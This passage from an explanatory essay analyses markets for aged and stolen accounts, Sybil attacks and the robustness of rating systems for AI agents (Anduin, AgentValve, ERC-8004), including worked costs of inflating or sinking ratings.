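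Strict rules in one country are unlikely to help much with AI agents. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts show a phone number, so an influence campaign needs local numbers, and prices on the two apps rose by 12% and 15% before national elections. The researchers found no such rise on Facebook or Instagram, where a Russian number works as well as an American one. Most customers of a translation agent will never see its phone number, so its operator can buy the cheapest one from any country.

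Closing individual vendors may not help for long. TwoLine's *What Happened to SMS-Activate?* (2026) reports that SMS-Activate, which sold verifications, had shut down and was still offline in May, and that rivals took over some of its customers. TwoLine is a newer competitor with an interest in saying so, but the pattern resembles the recovery after Twitter's purge.

### Old accounts and stolen accounts

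COTSI measures only the cost of opening an account. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and colleagues, 2024) reports prices for established accounts, based on 38,253 listings collected from 11 public marketplaces between February and June 2024. The median asking price was $14 for a Facebook account, $17 for X, $298 for Instagram, $755 for TikTok and $759 for YouTube. Sellers were mostly offering an audience as well as age. One told buyers they would save the months it can take to grow a new account.

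The $64 million total deserves little weight because more than half of it comes from 345 listings priced above $20,000 each, and nobody knows whether anyone paid those prices. The more useful finding is that the trade is open, even though all five platforms prohibit it.

Beluri and colleagues could see the profiles of 11,457 accounts and linked about a third of them to scam posts. They grouped posts by topic and read 25 from each group, so they probably counted some harmless posts as scams. Their definition of a scam post also includes "engagement bait" such as motivational greetings. The accounts were still for sale, so many of the posts may have come from sellers rather than buyers. For these reasons, the figure doesn't prove that a third of buyers are scammers.

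*SecuritySnack* (August 2026), a survey of such shops by the security firm DomainTools, shows the price of age more directly. One shop charged $9 for a new X account and $20 for an old one, or $8 and $19 each in packs of five. Either way, an old account cost $11 more, with no stated guarantee of its age. DomainTools didn't buy any accounts, so some of the shops may take the money without delivering an account.

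| What was for sale | Price | Source and period |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter account, usually about a month old, bought in bulk | $0.04 (median) | Thomas and colleagues, 2012–13 |
| X account on a public marketplace | $17 (median asking price) | Beluri and colleagues, 2024 |
| Phone verification for one X account | $0.10 (average) | University of Cambridge, 2024–25 |
| Single X account, new | $9 | DomainTools, 2026 |
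| Single X account, old | $20 | DomainTools, 2026 |

The first price is for orders of around 1,000 accounts and the last is for a single account, so accounts didn't necessarily become 500 times more expensive. Someone who can automate their own sign-ups pays closer to the wholesale price, and can then age the accounts for almost nothing by waiting.

Thieves don't have to wait for an account to age, because they can steal old ones from real people. *Consequences of Connectivity* (Thomas, Li and colleagues, 2014) identified 14 million hijacked Twitter accounts, including some that belonged to the site's most committed users. Geerling's *I almost got banned from Hacker News* quotes a moderator who blamed a burst of upvotes on the site in 2022 on a criminal service that stole users' accounts and sold votes and comments from them.

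DomainTools considers the sale of old, high-karma Reddit accounts near-certain evidence of theft, because earning karma takes years of real participation. Language models weaken this argument. An operator can now have an agent write plausible comments from 1,000 accounts for a year, so the shop may have created and aged some of these accounts itself, as it claims.

There is little direct evidence of AI agents running on bought accounts. The University of Cambridge mentions a network of 1,140 X accounts that used generative AI to hold automated conversations, but doesn't say how the network's controllers got the accounts. DomainTools found one shop selling accounts for ChatGPT, Grok and the coding tool Cursor alongside social media accounts. The shop takes bulk orders through an API and accepts digital dollars, so an agent with a wallet could probably buy an aged account, though neither source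 shows that an agent has done so.

Borrowed accounts are likely to be more common than bought ones, since borrowing doesn't require a market. An agent that works in a person's browser acts under that person's account and inherits its age and good standing. In both cases the site sees a ten-year-old account, but an agent is now making the decisions instead of the person who built up its history.

### Who pays most for a good name

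Economists studied the sale of reputations long before AI agents existed, mostly among ordinary firms. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, considers a market in which a firm's only asset is its name and customers can't see when the name changes hands. Both good and bad sellers buy names with good records. If only good sellers bought them, customers could trust a good name completely, which would give bad sellers a strong reason to buy one.

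A good seller gains more from buying a good name because they can keep it for longer, but they also have less need to buy one because they can build their own from nothing.

An aged account can be worth more to a bad seller than to a good one, as in this invented example. Suppose customers pay an extra $1 per job to any translation agent with at least 50 ratings, of which at least 98% are good. A careful operator with a new account will usually qualify after about 50 jobs, so buying an established record saves it about $50. A careless operator that botches one job in 20 will settle at around 95% good ratings, too low to keep earning the extra $1 on its own record. If it buys an account with 500 perfect ratings, however, its average will stay above 98% for about another 330 jobs, which makes the account worth about $330 to it, compared with $50 to the careful operator.

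The result depends on how customers read the record. If they looked only at the latest 50 ratings, the old ratings would protect the careless operator for about 40 jobs, and the careful operator could outbid it for the account. A lifetime average changes slowly after an account is sold, and that slowness also attracts bad buyers.

*Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2001) models a market in which firms can buy reputations. Only competent firms can choose to work hard, and customers get noisy evidence of which firms are competent. Competent newcomers tend to buy average reputations and improve them. Inept newcomers prefer either very good reputations, which they use up, or very bad ones, which are cheap.

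This makes sense given how people learn. When customers are unsure about a firm, a run of good work quickly changes their minds, so a competent buyer of the firm gains a lot. When they are already almost certain that it is good, more good work adds little, and they at first dismiss a few failures as bad luck, which benefits an inept buyer. For AI agents, this suggests that the most impressive records may attract the worst buyers, though only if customers can't detect the sale. These results are theoretical, and nobody seems to have tested them on sales of agent identities.

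### When a sale is harmless or useful

Selling an account misleads customers when the buyer doesn't also get what made its record good. If the translation operator sells its account name but keeps its model, instructions and staff, the buyer gets 500 ratings for work it had no part in. The ratings remain about as informative as they were before the sale if the buyer takes over the whole business and changes nothing. Ordinary companies change owners frequently, and their customers often have no reason to mind.

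Selling names can even make sellers behave better. In Cabral's model, a seller whose effort costs 0.6 can earn 0.4 by doing an honest job or 1 by cheating. Fear of losing future income keeps it honest, but an operator that plans to close next week has no future income to lose. If it can sell its good name for a price $S$, and cheating would ruin the name before the sale, honesty pays when

$$0.4 + S \geq 1,$$

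so a price of 0.6 is enough. The operator now has a reason to treat its last customer as well as its first.

Tadelis developed this idea in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (2002), which found that a market for names can give owners near retirement as much incentive to work as young owners have. The paper also found that letting customers see when a name has changed hands can leave the market as a whole worse off. If translation buyers stopped trusting any account that had ever been sold, the name would be worth nothing to a new owner, so $S$ would fall to zero and the retiring operator would cheat.

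That is a good reason not to treat every sale as fraud. But the benefit depends on buyers keeping up the quality, and an agent's new owner can reconfigure it in an afternoon.

### Agent identities that change hands

An early version of Ethereum's ERC-8004 standard lists marketplaces for browsing and transferring agents among its uses. Ratings stay with the token, so someone who buys the translation agent's identity also gets its 500 ratings.

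A token transfer is safer for the buyer than the old trade in accounts, because the previous owner can no longer control the identity. Account buyers faced a real risk of sellers keeping access. Merchants or their other customers logged back in to 10% of the Twitter accounts that Thomas and colleagues bought, and 6% ended up in use by someone else, though the team had deliberately left the passwords unchanged. The added security should, if anything, raise the price of a good record.

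Most transfers so far may have nothing to do with selling reputations. Xiong and colleagues found that an account associated with the platform Nookplot had registered 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. Execution Market, another platform, had transferred 125 of 194. The platforms appear to have been delivering these identities to their users. A customer who distrusted every transferred identity would reject thousands of agents just because they signed up through a platform.

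One remedy is for the registry to block transfers of identities between wallets. The owner could still sell the private key that controls the identity, but this is riskier for the buyer. The key of an ordinary blockchain wallet can't be changed like a password, so a seller who kept a copy could still use the identity. That risk would probably lower prices. But an owner who plans ahead can hold the identity in a wallet run by a small program that allows the key to be changed, which gives the buyer secure control without moving the identity. The ban would also hurt honest operators, because one whose key leaked could not move its record to a safe wallet.

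Another remedy is to allow transfers and show them to customers. A blockchain already does this, and a marketplace could display "new owner since March" beside the score. But control can change without a transfer. Xiong and colleagues found 605 identities in a shared contract belonging to the platform Olas, each linked to a separate service. If someone sold one of those services, its identity could stay in the shared contract.

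A registry could also reset the ratings whenever an identity changes hands. That removes the reason to buy a good record, but it lets owners clear a bad record by transferring the identity to a second wallet of their own. It would make more sense to discount the good ratings from before a transfer and keep the bad ones in full. An operator moving to a safer wallet would lose some credit for its good ratings under this rule, but could regain it by continuing to do good work.

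Platforms with ordinary accounts can look for signs of a sale. DomainTools recommends watching for accounts that sit idle for months and then become very active, and for a new location and device followed by a change of recovery email. Thomas and colleagues suggest asking users to confirm their email address again, since only 47% of the accounts they bought came with the email password. These checks suit people better than agents, because an operator may have good reasons to move an agent to a data centre in another country. A seller who knows about the email check can also include the password.

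Selling the company that operates the agent avoids all of these remedies, because the key, the wallet and the legal entity stay the same. Buying a company costs more than buying a $20 account, so it makes sense only for a more valuable record. Company formation firms have long sold "shelf companies", which they register and leave unused for years, to buyers who want an older incorporation date.

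## Many accounts under one controller

An operator can get its translation agent 500 good ratings without buying an account that already has them. It can open 500 customer accounts, have each one pay the agent a cent, and leave a good rating from each. The cents move between the operator's own wallets, so it loses only the transaction fees. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) puts the average fee for an x402 payment at 1.7 cents, so the fees for 500 payments come to $8.50.

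When a seller controls all 500 accounts that left ratings, the ratings reflect only the seller's opinion, but a customer will probably take them for 500 separate opinions. Each account may be years old and have a real payment behind its rating, so checking the accounts one at a time may not reveal that they have the same controller.

### Why extra identities are hard to prevent

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named this attack after a book about a woman said to have multiple personalities. The paper dealt with peer-to-peer networks, in which a computer might store copies of a file on several strangers' machines in case one loses or corrupts it. If one person runs all of those machines, the extra copies give no protection. Similarly, extra ratings give no added assurance if one person controls all the accounts that gave them.

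Douceur assumes that no trusted authority hands out one identity per participant. Participants must then test newcomers themselves or rely on others to vouch for them. A test has to demand something that one participant couldn't do twice in the time allowed, such as solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. But the weakest honest participant must also be able to solve it, so an attacker with $\rho$ times that participant's resources can pass under $\rho$ identities. Suppose the weakest participant's laptop needs one minute for the puzzle. An attacker with 10,000 times the laptop's computing power can solve 10,000 puzzles in that minute, and making the puzzle harder would exclude the laptop before it stopped the attacker.

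The tests also have to take place at the same time. If one identity solves its puzzle on Monday and another on Tuesday, the same laptop can solve both, and its owner can keep adding identities this way without limit. Tests of disk space are a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for pieces of the data that each identity agreed to store, but that data takes up most of an honest participant's disk.

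Vouching doesn't help much. Suppose a registry admits any agent that three existing members vouch for. Anyone who gets three identities in can have them vouch for an unlimited number of others. Even an attacker with one ordinary computer can get multiple identities admitted if members run their tests at different times. With 300 honest members, the attacker can use a new name with each of 100 groups of three and end up with 100 identities, each vouched for by three honest members.

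To rule all this out, participants would need nearly equal resources, every test would have to run simultaneously across the whole system, and the number of vouchers required would have to exceed the number of bad participants. Douceur concluded that no large system could meet these conditions. A market seems unlikely to meet them when some of its agents run on a phone and others in a data centre.

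An authority can solve the problem, but only as well as it checks identities. Douceur pointed out that many systems rely on one implicitly, for example by treating every internet address as a different participant. A site that asks for a phone number relies on phone companies in the same way, and at about ten cents per verification, an attacker can pose as 1,000 separate customers for about $100. Stronger checks on companies or people would cost an attacker more. But Reid and colleagues also describe open environments, in which agents use public infrastructure without any central governing authority, and these are close to the situation Douceur assumed.

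### Scores that treat everyone alike

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no score that treats all identities alike can make extra identities useless, so such a score can't substitute for preventing them.

Write the record as a network $G$, in which each point is a participant and each link shows how much one participant has paid or trusted another. A reputation function $F$ gives every participant $v$ a number $F_v(G)$. The function is *symmetric* if names make no difference to it, so that for any way $\sigma$ of relabelling the participants,

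$$F_{\sigma(v)}(\sigma(G)) = F_v(G).$$

Average star ratings and customer counts are symmetric, and so is PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages by their links. A scoring function is *nontrivial* if it ever gives two participants different scores. Here, it is *Sybil-proof* if a participant who scores below someone else can't catch up by creating identities and inventing dealings among them. The theorem is that no nontrivial symmetric function is Sybil-proof.

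The proof works by copying the whole network. Suppose a new translation agent $v$ scores less than the market leader $r$, so that $F_v(G) < F_r(G)$. The operator of $v$ creates a fake twin for every participant, including a twin $r'$ of the leader, and invents the same dealings among the twins as exist among the originals. The enlarged network $G'$ now consists of two identical halves. Swapping each participant with its twin leaves $G'$ exactly as it was, and since $F$ ignores names,

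$$F_{r'}(G') = F_r(G').$$

The operator of $v$ controls $r'$, so it now has an identity with the same score as the market leader.

This proof shows that an attack always exists, but not that it is cheap. The fees for copying a network of millions of payments would be high, though an attacker can usually succeed with far less than a full copy. Even so, the theorem is a strong reason to distrust the public scores that agent markets mostly use, including simple averages of the ratings in ERC-8004 registries. Xiong and colleagues suspected that most reviewers in those registries belonged to coordinated groups. An average or a total, however it is calculated, can't by itself show that the people behind it are independent.

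A score can avoid the theorem's limits by using information the attacker can't copy. One example is a verified company or person behind each account, though verification again requires the authority. Another is the identity of whoever is asking for the score.

### Starting from the buyer's own dealings

Suppose the purchasing company rates agents by how they connect to sellers it has already paid. The attacker's copy of the network includes a fake twin of the company, but the real company knows which of the two it is. It has no links to the fake half, so it gives every agent there a score of zero. Cheng and Friedman describe a family of such scores, based on paths and flows through the network, and give conditions under which they are Sybil-proof. The drawback is that an agent no longer has one public score, because each buyer sees a different one.

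The most common version uses maximum flow. It treats the record as a set of pipes and asks how much could flow from the buyer to an unfamiliar seller at once. Suppose the company has paid a proofreading agent $10 and is considering a translation agent that it has never used. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Draw a pipe from the company to the proofreader with a capacity of $10, the amount the company has paid.
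2. Draw a pipe from the proofreader to each of its other customers. The capacity is what that customer has paid the proofreader.
3. Draw a pipe from each of those customers to the translation agent. The capacity is what that customer has paid for translations.
4. Find the most that can flow from the company to the translation agent through all the pipes together.

Suppose one customer has paid $14 each to the proofreader and the translation agent, and another has paid $3 to each. Those two routes could carry $17, but only $10 can leave the company, so the translation agent scores 10.

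Now a rival operator opens 1,000 accounts, and each pays the operator's own translation agent $1,000. The operator can reuse the same money because every payment comes back to it. The last pipes are now enormous, but none of these accounts has paid the proofreader, so nothing can reach them from the company and the rival scores 0. To raise that score, the accounts must spend real money at the proofreader. If each spends one cent there, the total is $10 and the rival scores 10. A single account spending $10 would have earned the same score.

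This holds because the flow can never exceed the combined capacity of any set of pipes that would cut the buyer off from the seller if they were closed. If $\beta$ is what the buyer has paid its known sellers and $m$ is what the attacker's accounts have paid them, then

$$\text{attacker's score} \leq \min(\beta, m).$$

The formula doesn't include the number of fake accounts. In the example, the rival can't get above 10 even if it spends $1 million at the proofreader.

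The protection depends on the attacker having to pay someone it doesn't control and being unable to forge the record of that payment. When the record consists of unverified reports, a single genuine link can support many fakes.

### One link, many fakes

*Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* (Seuken and Parkes, 2014) studies networks in which participants do work for each other, such as sending files, and then report who did what. Nobody can check the reports. In the paper's example, an attacker earns an honest participant's trust by doing 10 units of work. It then creates three fake identities and reports that each did 10 units of work for it. Because the honest participant trusts the attacker, it now has reason to work for all three fakes. Once they have used up this trust, the attacker can create more.

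They proved that this weakness is general. Suppose that anyone who trusts a person must also be ready to work for everyone that person vouches for, however many there are. If the scores also treat strangers alike, ignore identities with no dealings and give nobody a reason to lie about their own record, an attacker can do a fixed amount of honest work and receive an unlimited amount in return.

Making trust run out as it is used limits what an attacker can gain. In one proposed design, each unit of work that an honest participant does on the attacker's recommendation uses up some of the credit the attacker earned. But as long as trust can pass to even one other identity, a fake identity can still obtain some work without lowering its creator's score. Fully preventing this would mean either giving up recommendations or giving participants a reason to hide their true dealings.

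In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) found a mistake in an earlier, 2011 version of the result. The proof left out the work an attacker must do to earn trust before the attack, and Seuken and Parkes agreed that this was a mistake. When that work is included, the attack in the proof brings only a limited gain.

Stannat and colleagues then showed that unlimited gains return when adding another fake doesn't lower the scores of the earlier ones. Maximum flow has this flaw even though it is Sybil-proof in Cheng and Friedman's sense. No single fake can score higher than its creator, but any number of fakes can each match the creator's score. In the translation example, the rival operator could spend its $10 at the proofreader once, open 100 translation agents, and have its customer accounts pay all of them in circles. Each agent would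 score 10, so a buyer cheated by one could next hire another run by the same operator.

A stricter rule would make all the sellers that depend on the same account share the score that one of them would have had alone. Stannat and colleagues prove that such a rule, together with several other conditions, limits the total score of an attacker's identities. They also acknowledge that it can lower honest participants' scores. If five good translation agents all connect to the company through the same proofreader, each may score less than it deserves because the other four exist.

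Limiting the scores doesn't always limit the harm, either. A version of PageRank that starts from one participant assigns scores that total at most 1. An attacker can still get unlimited work under this version, for example by adding one fake identity and inventing two very large dealings with it.

Seuken and Parkes note that real money would make much of this easier. If work and payment are inseparable, a fake identity can buy only what its creator funds, so the creator gains nothing by inventing it. Payments between AI agents come closer to this than file sharing did, since a public blockchain shows that the money moved, though not that anyone did the work.

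### Ratings built from payments

The largest test of these ideas on agent payments is Anduin, a rating system from the payments company Circle. Ramji and colleagues collected data on 66 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million in total, from late March to late August 2026. About 163,000 buyers paid about 50,000 sellers, and half of the payments were for a cent or less.

They calculated ratings from the 90 days before 21 June and then checked which new seller each buyer paid first in the following 30 days. Of the 136,646 buyers who had paid someone in the 90 days, only 3,656 paid anyone again in the next 30. The test covered just 813 of those, who chose a seller that was new to them and that at least two buyers had already used. They had an average of 381 sellers to choose from, so a random guess would have been right about one time in 400.

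Some of the rules they compared are simple. A usage count ranks sellers by how much business they get from all customers. Collaborative filtering, which online shops use to suggest what similar customers bought, counts only customers who share a seller with the buyer. A variant adds up how much those customers spent.

The other three rules use flow. Plain maximum flow often can't separate good sellers from each other, because many of them reach the limit set by the buyer's own spending, and it produced ties for 78% of buyers. Ramji and colleagues therefore loosened it in two ways. In the translation example, where the honest agent scored 10, their summed rule lets up to $10 flow from the company to each of the two customers separately. The $14 customer can then contribute 10 and the $3 customer 3, for a score of 13. Their amplified rule gives the two customers a combined limit of $20, so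 both count in full and the score is 17. Under both rules, an attacker's score still can't exceed what its accounts spend at the buyer's known sellers.

| Rating rule | Buyer's next new seller ranked first | Cost to rank first for all 813 buyers | Cost to reach everyone's top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage count | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Spending by shared customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
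| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The amplified rule did best overall. Giving less weight to very large payments raised its accuracy to 23.6%, compared with 3.7% for usage counts. Taking first place with all 813 buyers would cost an attacker the equivalent of 20% of those buyers' total spending, compared with 0.9% under collaborative filtering.

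The comparison with usage counts makes the rule look better at prediction than it is. Collaborative filtering was right 23.2% of the time, so flow adds almost nothing to accuracy. It does make an attack cost about 23 times as much. That is worthwhile, since a shop-style recommendation that an attacker can capture for $358 is of little use to software that spends money unattended.

The highest cost in the table, $217,539 for usage counts, is misleading. It covers 12.8 million transaction fees, although the data contained only 136,646 buyers, so it seems to be based on a rule that counts payments. Under the paper's own definition, which counts different buyers, the top place would cost at most about $2,300.

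Individual buyers can also differ greatly from the 20% figure. The biggest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could rank first for that buyer for $291, or 2.3% of that sum. The attack would still be worthwhile for a fraudster who expects to take more than $291 from this buyer. Buyers who pick from a list of 25 also have less protection, because an attacker can get onto every buyer's list for a total of $554.

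Ramji and colleagues calculate the cost of promoting one dishonest seller at a time. Since the system rates each seller separately, the problem Stannat and colleagues found also applies here. After spending the $8,259, an attacker could connect the same fake customers to dozens of its own sellers for little more than the extra fees. The calculation also counts money spent at honest sellers as lost, although the attacker gets data or computing power in return. The attack costs less if the attacker wanted those anyway.

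Anduin's guarantee assumes that the attacker controls none of the sellers the buyer already knows. This is a strong assumption, because a seller counts as known if the buyer has ever paid it, and 51% of the buyer-seller pairs in the data had only one payment between them. In those pairs, the buyer may have been disappointed and never returned.

Suppose the attacker secretly owns the proofreader that the company paid $10. The attacker's fake customers can now pay the proofreader without losing the money. Under plain maximum flow, this gets the attacker's translation agent a score of only 10, because only $10 can leave the company. The summed and amplified rules are more accurate, but they fail badly when the assumption is wrong, because each fake customer can add another 10. A thousand of them would produce a score of 10,000 for about $34 in fees.

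The test also measures whether buyers chose a seller, which is only a proxy for whether the seller was good. Buyers may choose the same seller because they follow the same directory listing or run copies of the same script. Hodge's analysis suggests that agents were behind only a small part of the money moving through x402, so the results may reflect scripts more than agents choosing with care. The authors also worked at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most x402 payments, so their employer benefits if payment histories turn out to be valuable. These problems don't undermine the mathematics, but they are a reason to want an independent test that uses refunds, complaints or checked work.

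Another version of the rule counted the days on which a buyer had paid a seller, which reduces the effect of a burst of payments on one afternoon. It was the most accurate version, at 25.5%. Ramji and colleagues left it out of their main attack estimates because they could not put a price on waiting a day. That price is probably low for an attacker, as it is for anyone who ages accounts in bulk.

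### Limiting the money at risk

A buyer may not need to know which accounts are fake if it can limit what they could take. Tran, Min and colleagues applied this idea to votes in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (2009). Their system limits an attacker's bogus votes to roughly the number of trust links the attacker has with honest users, however many accounts the attacker creates.

Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, apply it to payments between agents. In their system each link in a trust network works like a credit limit. Suppose the company trusts the proofreader up to $10, and the proofreader trusts a translation agent up to $10. If the company wants to pay the translation agent $5, a program on the blockchain checks that both links have $5 free, makes the payment and reserves $5 on each link. What happens next depends on the company's feedback:

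- If the company is satisfied, the program frees the $5 on both links and adds a new $5 link directly from the company to the translation agent.
- If the company gives neutral feedback or none before a deadline, the program frees the $5 and adds nothing.
- If the company complains, both links permanently lose $5.

At any moment, honest agents can't lose more to dishonest ones than the total value of the links from the honest side to the dishonest side. An attacker could place 100 more translation agents behind the one that the proofreader trusts, and have them trust each other for $1 million, but every payment from the company would still pass through the same $10 link. Reserving the money fixes the weakness in maximum-flow ratings, because once one fake has used the $10, nothing is left for the other 99.

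Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with up to 10,000 fake identities. The amount at risk stayed constant, whereas it grew 10,000-fold under a rule based on total positive ratings. This is some evidence that the program works correctly, but it adds little to the mathematical proof, which already guarantees the limit.

A malicious buyer can also pay for a service and complain without cause, which destroys trust between honest agents all along the route. To limit the damage, the protocol caps the length of routes and requires the buyer to have paid honest sellers before it can use their links. If a route has at most $H$ links, attackers can destroy at most $H-1$ dollars of trust between honest agents for each dollar they pay those agents. On a network built from real Ethereum transfers, with routes of up to eight links, five simulated attackers destroyed an average of $3.60 of trust per dollar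 paid, which a competitor might consider worth the money.

The guarantee covers what honest agents could lose at one moment, but losses can add up over time. If the company discovers the mistakes in a translated contract only after the deadline for feedback, the program has already freed the $10 and the same operator can take it again. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest different deadlines for different services. An operator can also earn larger limits through good work, then cheat when there is more to take.

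The system starts with a set of accounts, called TrustRoots, that everyone assumes to be honest and that extend the first links. It therefore still needs Douceur's authority, but for a much smaller job than checking every participant.

Today's agent markets may also have too few links for this to work well. The network from Ethereum had 1,055 accounts and 1,628 links. Of 100 test payments, 44 were larger than its links could carry by any route, and even the loosest settings let through only 50. On denser artificial networks, nearly all payments went through. Approving a common payment cost between 4 and 21 cents on Ethereum, many times the price of a typical x402 purchase. A one-cent loss is hardly worth insuring against, so AgentValve makes more sense for payments of many dollars.

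### No links, no score

All the methods that start from the buyer's own dealings put newcomers at a disadvantage. In Anduin, a new translation agent has no rating for a buyer until it is paid by someone who has bought from one of the same sellers as that buyer. These methods cannot distinguish an excellent new agent from a new fake, so they protect the buyer by trusting neither.

New buyers have the reverse problem, because they see no ratings until they have made a payment. Ramji and colleagues suggest that they start from a vetted list of sellers, which again means relying on an authority. A single payment produces the first personal ratings, but they take time to cover much of the market. With 15 days of history, 29.5% of the 813 buyers went on to choose a seller missing from their personal ratings. With 90 days, the figure was 9.3%.

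AgentValve lets a new seller pay a nonrefundable fee and receive a trust limit of the same amount from a TrustRoot, if the TrustRoot has any trust left to give. A fraudster who pays $20 to steal $20 gains nothing, provided the victims complain in time. An honest translation agent that charges five cents an invoice pays the same fee and would need 400 jobs to take in $20.

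## Ratings that reflect no real transaction

Most public agent ratings are numbers posted from one blockchain wallet about another wallet's agent, and they don't depend on anyone's record of payments. The largest open collection is in the registries of *ERC-8004*, a standard written by people who work at the wallet company MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase. Anyone can download all of it, so it is a good place to test whether ratings reflect real transactions.

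### Submitting a rating

To rate the translation agent, a customer calls a function named giveFeedback from its own wallet and pays the blockchain's transaction fee. The customer must supply the agent's number and a value, and can add the service address it used, a link to a longer report, and two tags describing what the value measures. The registry stores the value and the tags. The customer can later revoke the rating, which marks it as revoked without deleting it, and anyone can attach a reply.

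QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) explains that the registry takes the reviewer's address from the transaction itself, so nobody can post a rating in another wallet's name. A platform also can't invent good reviews or quietly delete bad ones. These are advantages over an ordinary shop's database, but the registry shows only which wallet posted a rating, not whether that wallet ever hired the agent.

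QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows one such rating. On 7 February 2026 a wallet gave agent 1380 on Base 100 points under the tag "standards-compliant" and commented that the agent's interoperability "fosters safer cross-contract collaboration". A second page with the same title shows another 100 for the same agent less than three hours later, with vague praise for its governance features. Neither comment mentions a task or a payment.

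The value can be a score out of 100 or another kind of measurement. ChaosChain's *ERC-8004 Trustless Agents Reference Implementation* gives examples including a quality rating, a percentage of time online and a trading loss. The registry would store both revenue of $560 and a response time of 560 milliseconds as 560, with only the tag to distinguish them.

An earlier draft limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required customers to get the agent's signed permission before posting one. According to that draft, permission would only partly reduce spam, because an operator could sign permissions for its own fake customers. The version now in use doesn't require permission, so an agent can't stop an unhappy customer from rating it, but a competitor who has never hired the agent can rate it too.

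The registry's one remaining rule against self-rating rejects ratings from the wallet that owns an agent and from any wallet the owner has authorised to manage it. The rule applies to addresses rather than people, so an operator can send a few cents to a new wallet and rate its own agent from there. QuickNode confirms that the registry requires no stake and no minimum wallet age.

The standard leaves the other defences to its users. Its averaging function requires the caller to supply a list of reviewers, which encourages buyers to think about whose ratings should count. It can also filter by tag. But a carelessly written program can fetch all of an agent's reviewers from the registry and pass them all back. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* predicts that most scores will rely on reviewers with good reputations or on trusted sources, such as a company that regularly tests whether agents respond.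 According to Xiong and colleagues, the reviewer-reputation systems that the standard depends on don't exist yet.

### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch until 13 May 2026. They found 155,300 ratings and 173,473 agents. Few of the agents had a valid file listing a service.

Reviewers often rated agents that nobody could have found through the registry. Of the 28,592 rated agents on Base, 11,800 had no registration file, so the registry held no description of what they did or how to reach them.

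The study sets four conditions for relying on an average rating. The ratings must share a common scale. A few malicious reviewers must not be able to move the average wherever they like. Each rating must reflect a real interaction, and manipulating the score must cost more than it gains. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the registry currently meets none of these conditions.

The easiest problem to see is that ratings have no common scale. On Ethereum, some reviewers used the tag "review" for marks out of 5 and others for marks out of 100. If two customers give the translation agent full marks, one as 5 out of 5 and the other as 100 out of 100, its average is 52.5. Under SATI, catalogues should convert five stars to 100, but the registry doesn't enforce this. On Base, 764 values were above 100, of which 730 were revenue figures. Another 2,946 values carried the tag "trade", and all were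 0. Filtering by tag keeps revenue out of a quality score, but it doesn't help when reviewers use the same tag for different scales.

### The price of five points

To see how easily someone can move an average, suppose the translation agent has 20 ratings that average 85, and a customer's software hires only agents with at least 90. If an agent has $n$ ratings with an average of $m$, a single extra rating of

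$$x = (n+1)\tau - nm$$

moves the average to any target $\tau$. Here that is $21 \times 90 - 20 \times 85 = 190$. The registry accepts numbers up to $10^{38}$ in either direction, so it would accept 190.

A competitor could use the same trick to lower the agent's average to 60 with one rating of −440. A larger number of honest ratings gives little protection, because the attacker can post a more extreme one. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

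Capping ratings at 100 stops this, but the operator can still post several top ratings. The number it needs is

$$k = \left\lceil n\,\frac{\tau-m}{100-\tau} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For the translation agent this is $20 \times 5/10 = 10$. Ten ratings of 100 bring the total to 2,700 points over 30 ratings, an average of exactly 90.

Xiong and colleagues found that the median fee for posting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. The single rating of 190 would incur this fee once. The ten capped ratings would cost 55 cents on Ethereum, 4.2 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 2.7 cents on Base, plus a little to fund new wallets.

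Most agents' scores are even easier to raise than this one's, because they have so few ratings. Among tags that seem to use a 100-point scale, the median agent on each blockchain needed one top rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

These attacks work against software that averages everyone's ratings, a practice the standard warns against. QuickNode's explorer ignores values outside 0 to 100, so the rating of 190 would have no effect there. It also gives less weight to wallets with little history, which makes ten new wallets less useful. But an attacker can get around this by building up the wallets' history in advance, as sellers of aged accounts do.

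Xiong and colleagues compare the cost of an attack with what agents earn. Among agents on Base with at least one payment that the team could attribute to them, the median amount received through x402 was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. The median is 259 times the cost of one rating, but an agent's past income isn't what an attacker would gain by changing its score. A more useful measure is the number of extra jobs that would pay for the attack. If the translation agent charges five cents an invoice, one extra job more than covers the 2.7 cents that ten ratings cost on Base. On Ethereum it would need 11 extra jobs, which still doesn't seem like much of a deterrent.

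### Ratings without evidence

A reviewer can attach a file with proof of payment or a reference to a specific task, but almost nobody does. Xiong and colleagues found neither in 98.7% of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and all 29,444 on BNB Smart Chain.

Only 6.2% of the reviewers on Base had ever sent anyone the kind of digital-dollar transfer that x402 uses, so few could have been x402 customers who didn't document the payment. That 6.2% wrote 5.1% of the ratings. Some of their transfers probably had nothing to do with the agent they rated, so the share of ratings backed by an x402 payment is probably even smaller.

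The other 95% aren't necessarily fake. A customer may have paid by an ordinary transfer or from another wallet, or used a free service. A monitoring company that tests whether an agent is online really does interact with it, but pays nothing. Many of the common tags on Base, such as "contractrisk" and "counterparty", concern risk, which suggests automated assessments more than customer reviews. Such ratings might be useful, but a buyer would be wrong to read 500 of them as the opinions of 500 satisfied customers.

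### What a shared funder shows

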